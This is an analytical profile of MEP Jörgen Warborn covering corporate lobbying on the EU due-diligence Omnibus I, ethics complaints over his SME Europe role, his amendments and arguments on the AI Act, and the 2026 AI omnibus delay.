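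DeSmog's *‘Divide and Conquer’* reported on the same documents, more than 150 pages in all, and dated the plan about Warborn to July 2025. Teneo, the public relations firm that coordinated the companies, replied that its meeting requests had clearly named the companies involved. TotalEnergies said its views in the group matched those it expressed in public.

SOMO had also reported that ExxonMobil met Warborn in February and March 2025, before he published his draft. *How Big Oil kills sustainability and climate legislation* (Versteeg, 2025) reported that the company's four main demands were to drop the transition plans, drop the liability rules, limit checks to large direct suppliers, and limit foreign companies' duties to their business in the EU.

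The documents are good evidence that the companies tried to influence him, but weaker evidence that they succeeded. Warborn proposed dropping the transition plans in June, a month before the plan that DeSmog describes. He also had other reasons to want these rules cut. In February the Commission had proposed dropping EU-wide liability, and in its August trade deal with the United States the EU promised to propose changes to the rules on both liability and transition plans. ExxonMobil did not get everything it wanted, since the final law still covers risks beyond direct suppliers. Warborn said he turned to the right because he needed a majority.

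In *Warborn in the USA* (2026), the French environmental association Bloom goes much further, accusing him of betraying the EU's interests as part of a strategy devised by fossil fuel lobbies and the Trump administration. SOMO's documents do not establish this. They show that companies planned to put pressure on him, but not that he worked for them.

### SME Europe and his standing in the EPP

Warborn became president of SME Global in April 2024 and of SME Europe that September. SME Europe campaigns for small and medium-sized companies and is linked to the European People's Party. The two posts give him a platform on business policy alongside his work as the EPP group's trade coordinator. His SME Europe presidency also led to a formal complaint.

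On 15 December 2025, the day before the final vote, ten civil society organisations asked the Parliament's advisory committee on members' conduct to investigate Warborn. Transparency International EU announced the complaint in *Ten civil society organisations submit conflict-of-interest complaint on leading Omnibus MEP* (Jansen, 2025). The Good Lobby's *Ethics Complaint Against Omnibus I's rapporteur MEP Warborn* (2025) argued that he was leading the Parliament's work on the rules while heading a lobby organisation that wanted them dismantled, and said he had declared no conflict of interest when he took on the role in March 2025.

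Bloom announced its own complaint the same day and accused him of concealing the presidency, according to Agence Europe's *Omnibus I* (2025).

The EPP Group (2025) answered two days later that the allegations were "without merit". It said the presidency was an honorary post, Warborn had declared it openly, and he had followed all the transparency rules. If so, Bloom's charge of concealment is wrong. The other complaint is harder to dismiss, because an MEP can list a post openly and still have to declare it as a conflict when he takes charge of a related law. The EPP says the post created no conflict.

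Warborn is one of the EPP's leading figures on competitiveness. His colleagues trusted him with an important part of their programme, were quick to defend him, and stayed with him when the work became controversial. Of the 178 EPP members who took part in the final vote, 175 supported the law. This does not show that he sets the policy, however. The Commission chose which laws to reopen, and national leaders pushed for deeper cuts on due diligence than he had first proposed.

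In December 2025 Warborn called Omnibus I "an important first step" in simplifying EU rules. The Parliament's page on him lists three contributions to the March 2026 debate on "better law-making", the EU's term for checking that its rules work, are proportionate and do not cover matters better left to national governments.

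## What has he said and done about regulating artificial intelligence?

Warborn wanted the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, to cover fewer uses and cost companies less, and he doubted that the EU needed such a law. Most of his recorded work on the subject dates from 2020 to 2022. When the EU postponed important parts of the Act in 2026, he voted for the delay, but his party colleague Arba Kokalari led the work on it.

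### The special committee on AI

From September 2020 to March 2022, Warborn was a substitute on the Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence in a digital age. The committee studied how AI would affect the economy and society and drafted recommendations, but it could not make law. The EPP Group's booklet on the committee's work lists him as one of the group's eight substitutes.

Axel Voss, a German EPP member, wrote the committee's report, which the full Parliament adopted by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, the report's main message was that the EU had fallen behind China and the United States and should act as a global standard-setter. Warborn shared the worry about falling behind but was much less keen on the EU leading through rules.

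### His amendments to the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and barely regulates most others. "High-risk" uses, such as software that helps choose job applicants or run a power grid, fall in between. Companies that supply these systems must control the risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Most of the Act's costs come from the high-risk category, so much of the argument was about which uses to include in it.

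Warborn was a shadow rapporteur for the transport committee's opinion on regulating artificial intelligence. The opinion advised the internal market and civil liberties committees, which led the Parliament's work. He was not a member of either committee.

Parltrack's *Activities of Jörgen WARBORN related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 95 amendments to the proposed AI Act under his name, 32 filed in the transport committee in May 2022 and 63 in the two lead committees that June. Some appear in both sets. Colleagues probably signed many of them too, so they are good evidence of what he supported but not of what he wrote himself.

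The table compares some of them with the Commission's proposal and the final law. Parltrack shows no replacement text for several of the passages on police use, new high-risk uses and the database, which suggests that he wanted to delete those passages.

| Subject | Commission, 2021 | Warborn's amendments, 2022 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public | Banned, with exceptions | Allowed as a high-risk use | Banned, with exceptions |
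| AI in recruitment | High-risk, including screening applications | High-risk only if it makes the final decision | High-risk, including filtering applications |
| Data for high-risk systems | Relevant, representative, free of errors and complete | Relevant and representative | Relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete |
| Maximum fine for most breaches, whichever is higher | €20m or 4% of turnover | €1m or 1% of turnover | €15m or 3% of turnover |
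| Adding new high-risk uses | The Commission can do it | Only through a new law | The Commission can do it |
| Public database of high-risk systems | Yes | No | Yes |

He was right to object to the data rule. Companies could not have complied with the Commission's wording, because no large dataset is complete and free of errors. The final Act softened that wording.

The recruitment amendment is harder to defend. An employer might use software to discard 480 of 500 applications before a manager chooses from the rest. Warborn's version would not have treated that software as high-risk, because the manager makes the final decision, even though the software had already rejected 480 applicants.

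The change on facial recognition would have mattered most for civil liberties. The Commission's exceptions included searching for missing children, preventing a terrorist attack and finding suspects in serious crimes. Moving the technology to the high-risk list would have kept duties on testing, records and oversight. But those duties mainly govern how well a system works, and police can still use an accurate system to track people going to a demonstration. Limits on when the police could use it would have depended much more on national law.

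The Commission's proposal would have allowed fines of up to €80 million for most breaches by a company with a turnover of €2 billion. Warborn's amendment would have reduced that maximum to €20 million. The final maximum is €60 million.

He also wanted the Commission to review the list of high-risk uses every year and propose a new law if the list needed changing. That would have given elected politicians more control over which companies face the rules, but EU laws take years to pass. ChatGPT came out about five months after the second batch of amendments, and lawmakers then had to write rules for general-purpose models while still negotiating the Act. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists safeguards on such models first among the law's main points.

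Several amendments dealt with overlapping rules. Warborn wanted to exempt high-risk systems that other EU laws for their industry already covered, and to make the Commission look for gaps in vehicle law before adding AI requirements to it. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Transport and Tourism* (2022) also called for avoiding "double regulation", but it asked for a right to object to decisions made solely by AI and for protection of transport workers managed by algorithms. Josianne Cutajar, a Maltese Socialist, drafted the opinion for the committee, so it cannot be taken as a statement of Warborn's own views.

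Other amendments would have helped companies in smaller ways. They would have required every country to set up a single contact point for businesses, let companies keep their documents for five years instead of ten, and exempted research systems. The final Act exempts scientific research in nearly the same words. Warborn also wanted governments to repay a company's costs and lost revenue if they restricted its product without justification. That is fair to the company, but it could make an authority hesitate to act on serious but incomplete evidence of danger.

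The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Among EPP members, 153 voted for it, one voted against, four abstained and 20 did not vote, but these totals do not show how Warborn voted.

### His case against the proposal

Warborn explained his thinking in an interview with the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, which lobbies for Swedish companies. The undated interview took place after the April 2021 proposal, while the Council and the Parliament were debating it. The questions were friendly, and the confederation's introduction criticised the proposal as too broad, vague and expensive.

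He called himself "a huge technology optimist" and traced his interest to the IT and telecoms companies he ran in the 1990s. He said that "artificial intelligence is the rocket that will take us into the future", and gave the examples of vehicles that prevent collisions and healthcare software that identifies patients at risk.

Most fundamentally, he questioned the need for the law. "I'm not convinced that we need a technology-specific AI directive at all", he said, because existing law already forbids discrimination, breaches of privacy and intentional harm. These laws do cover many of the harms people worry about with AI. But a rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination has to find out how the software ranked the applications, which is difficult without records. Much of the damage AI can do is also unintentional, as when a medical system misses a disease in patients unlike those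 in its data. Product safety and liability law cover some such cases, though patients can claim damages only after they have been harmed.

The AI Act tries to prevent harm before a system goes on sale, and the Commission's proposal allowed high-risk systems onto the market only if they met certain requirements. In the interview, Warborn objected to authorities that turn up with "a stick and a load of fines after the fact". Relying on existing law would often mean penalising companies after the fact too, although he wanted authorities to help them comply first.

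The Commission also wanted a single law to stop each EU country from imposing its own restrictions on AI. Warborn agreed that the rules must apply in exactly the same way throughout the EU, and called the size of the internal market Europe's greatest strength in encouraging digitalisation. The Commission had proposed a regulation, which applies directly in every EU country, whereas a directive leaves each country to write its own version. Warborn's demand for uniform rules was therefore a good argument for a regulation, although he doubted that one was necessary.

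Warborn said that if the EU insisted on a law, it should deal precisely with high-risk AI and not take "a shotgun-approach against all AI development". The Commission agreed with the principle, and its proposal limited the high-risk category to systems with a significant harmful effect on health, safety or fundamental rights. They disagreed over which uses of AI to restrict, and his amendments show his position on that more clearly than the interview does. For instance, he said the law should focus on protecting sensitive personal data, but he backed lifting the ban on live facial recognition by the police.

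His point about small companies is stronger, because a start-up with ten employees usually cannot hire consultants or experts to work through a complicated law, as a large company can. He wanted to spare small businesses that do not use high-risk systems from unnecessary complications, which would reduce public protection only slightly. The case for relief is weaker when a small company makes a high-risk product, because a faulty medical system is just as dangerous when a start-up makes it.

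Warborn also thought that public debate focused too much on the risks of AI. He argued that this slowed progress, and that strict rules would mean other countries developed the technology Europeans use, leaving Europe with less prosperity and control. He offered no figures for this. Foreign companies would still have to follow the rules when selling in Europe, because the proposal also covered systems whose output people use in the EU. But they have a real advantage in being able to develop and grow in a less regulated home market first.

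The Parliament's lead committees thought rules could help AI spread. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, they cited the technology's major impact on society and "the need to build trust". The confederation also called trust a condition for using AI successfully. Warborn did not say how companies would earn that trust with less regulation, though he wanted the law to guarantee safety.

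In the interview, Warborn did not mention several risks that his own colleagues took seriously. In the EPP booklet, Voss and Eva Maydell, the group's coordinator on the special committee, warned about deepfakes and disinformation, harm to children online, and the use of AI for mass surveillance. They called the threat to democracy "particularly acute". The comparison is a little unfair to him because their text is from 2024, after chatbots and image generators had become popular. But the 2021 proposal already covered social scoring and police surveillance, and he mentioned neither. He also did not discuss the misuse of powerful AI systems or the possibility that people could lose control of them, though he did warn that Europe could lose control to countries that develop more of the technology.

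### The September 2025 seminar

On 23 September 2025 Warborn hosted a breakfast seminar at the Parliament on technology rules with SME Europe, the business network he leads. SME Europe's *From Red Tape to Growth* (2025) summarises what each speaker said.

Warborn recalled that early incentives had made computers widely available in Sweden and helped produce a generation of entrepreneurs. He said Europe needed to make similar choices to realise its potential in AI. Regulation, in the summary's words, "must target real problems, not impose pre-emptive restrictions". He also wanted more capital for growing companies, more talent from abroad and new export markets.

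This was close to what he had said in the interview but went further in one respect. The AI Act's high-risk rules are meant to prevent problems before they occur, so his principle, taken literally, would rule out most of them. Waiting for real problems makes sense when the harm is small and easy to put right, but less so for software in a hospital or a power grid, where the first problem could be a death or a blackout.

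At the seminar, Martin Thelle of Implement Consulting estimated that generative AI could add up to €1.4 trillion to the EU economy, and warned that complex regulation could reduce the productivity gains by more than 30 per cent. Maria Ramstedt of Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, said that combining the AI Act's high-risk duties with industry-specific rules could create uncertainty. She called for a "digital omnibus" to map the overlaps.

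Mignon Lebon, from the Dutch representation to the EU, partly disagreed. She argued that regulation can also be a strength because it gives companies legal certainty and makes their systems work together across borders.

### The AI omnibus

By then Warborn's party leader, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause. He was the first head of government to do so, in June 2025, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025).

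The Commission proposed the AI omnibus on 19 November. It wanted to hold back the high-risk rules until the technical standards and other support that companies need to comply were ready, as the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise's *EU pauses rules on high-risk AI* (2025) explained. The Parliament preferred fixed dates, and the final law has them:

- Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, must comply from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026.
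- High-risk AI built into products that EU safety laws cover must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.
- Companies with AI generators already on the market before August 2026 got until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable labels to their output.

The omnibus also bans "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. AI in machinery now has to meet only the safety rules for machinery, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. In his 2022 amendments, Warborn had sought that kind of exemption for many more products.

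Kokalari was co-rapporteur for the internal market committee (IMCO), and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, for the civil liberties committee. Kokalari told the Parliament "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". McNamara put more weight on legal certainty and preserving the Act's structure.

| Stage in 2026 | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees, March | 101 | 9 | 8 |
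| Parliament's position, March | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| Final vote, 16 June | 423 | 57 | 174 |

According to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026), EU governments adopted the law on 29 June, about a month before the stand-alone rules would have started to apply.

Kai Zenner, who runs the office of EPP member Voss, and Hallensleben objected to a delay in *Don't abandon our values*, arguing that the EU should stay the course on AI regulation. The Commission was reportedly considering a pause at the time because of problems with technical standards, resistance from industry and geopolitical tensions, including direct requests from the US government.

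The coalition was very different from the one Warborn had used for Omnibus I. The EPP, the Socialists and Renew supplied 338 of the 423 votes in favour, enough to pass the law on their own. Most members of the three groups to the EPP's right abstained, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Most Greens voted for the law, and most of the Left voted against.

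Warborn must have voted for it. All 21 Swedish MEPs took part, none of them abstained, and no EPP member voted against.

Beyond that vote, there is little evidence of what he thought of the delay. Partei des Fortschritts, a small German party, lists his 17 contributions in the full Parliament from October 2024 to December 2025, and none of the speeches that have a text there is about the AI Act. The closest is a February 2025 speech on communications networks, in which he called for private investment, less red tape and a Europe whose "digital future" no single country or company could dictate.

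He had supported a more limited delay in 2022. The Commission's original proposal would have allowed fines 12 months after the Act entered into force, a year before most of the duties applied. One of the amendments under his name changed this to 24 months, so that companies would not face fines until those duties applied.
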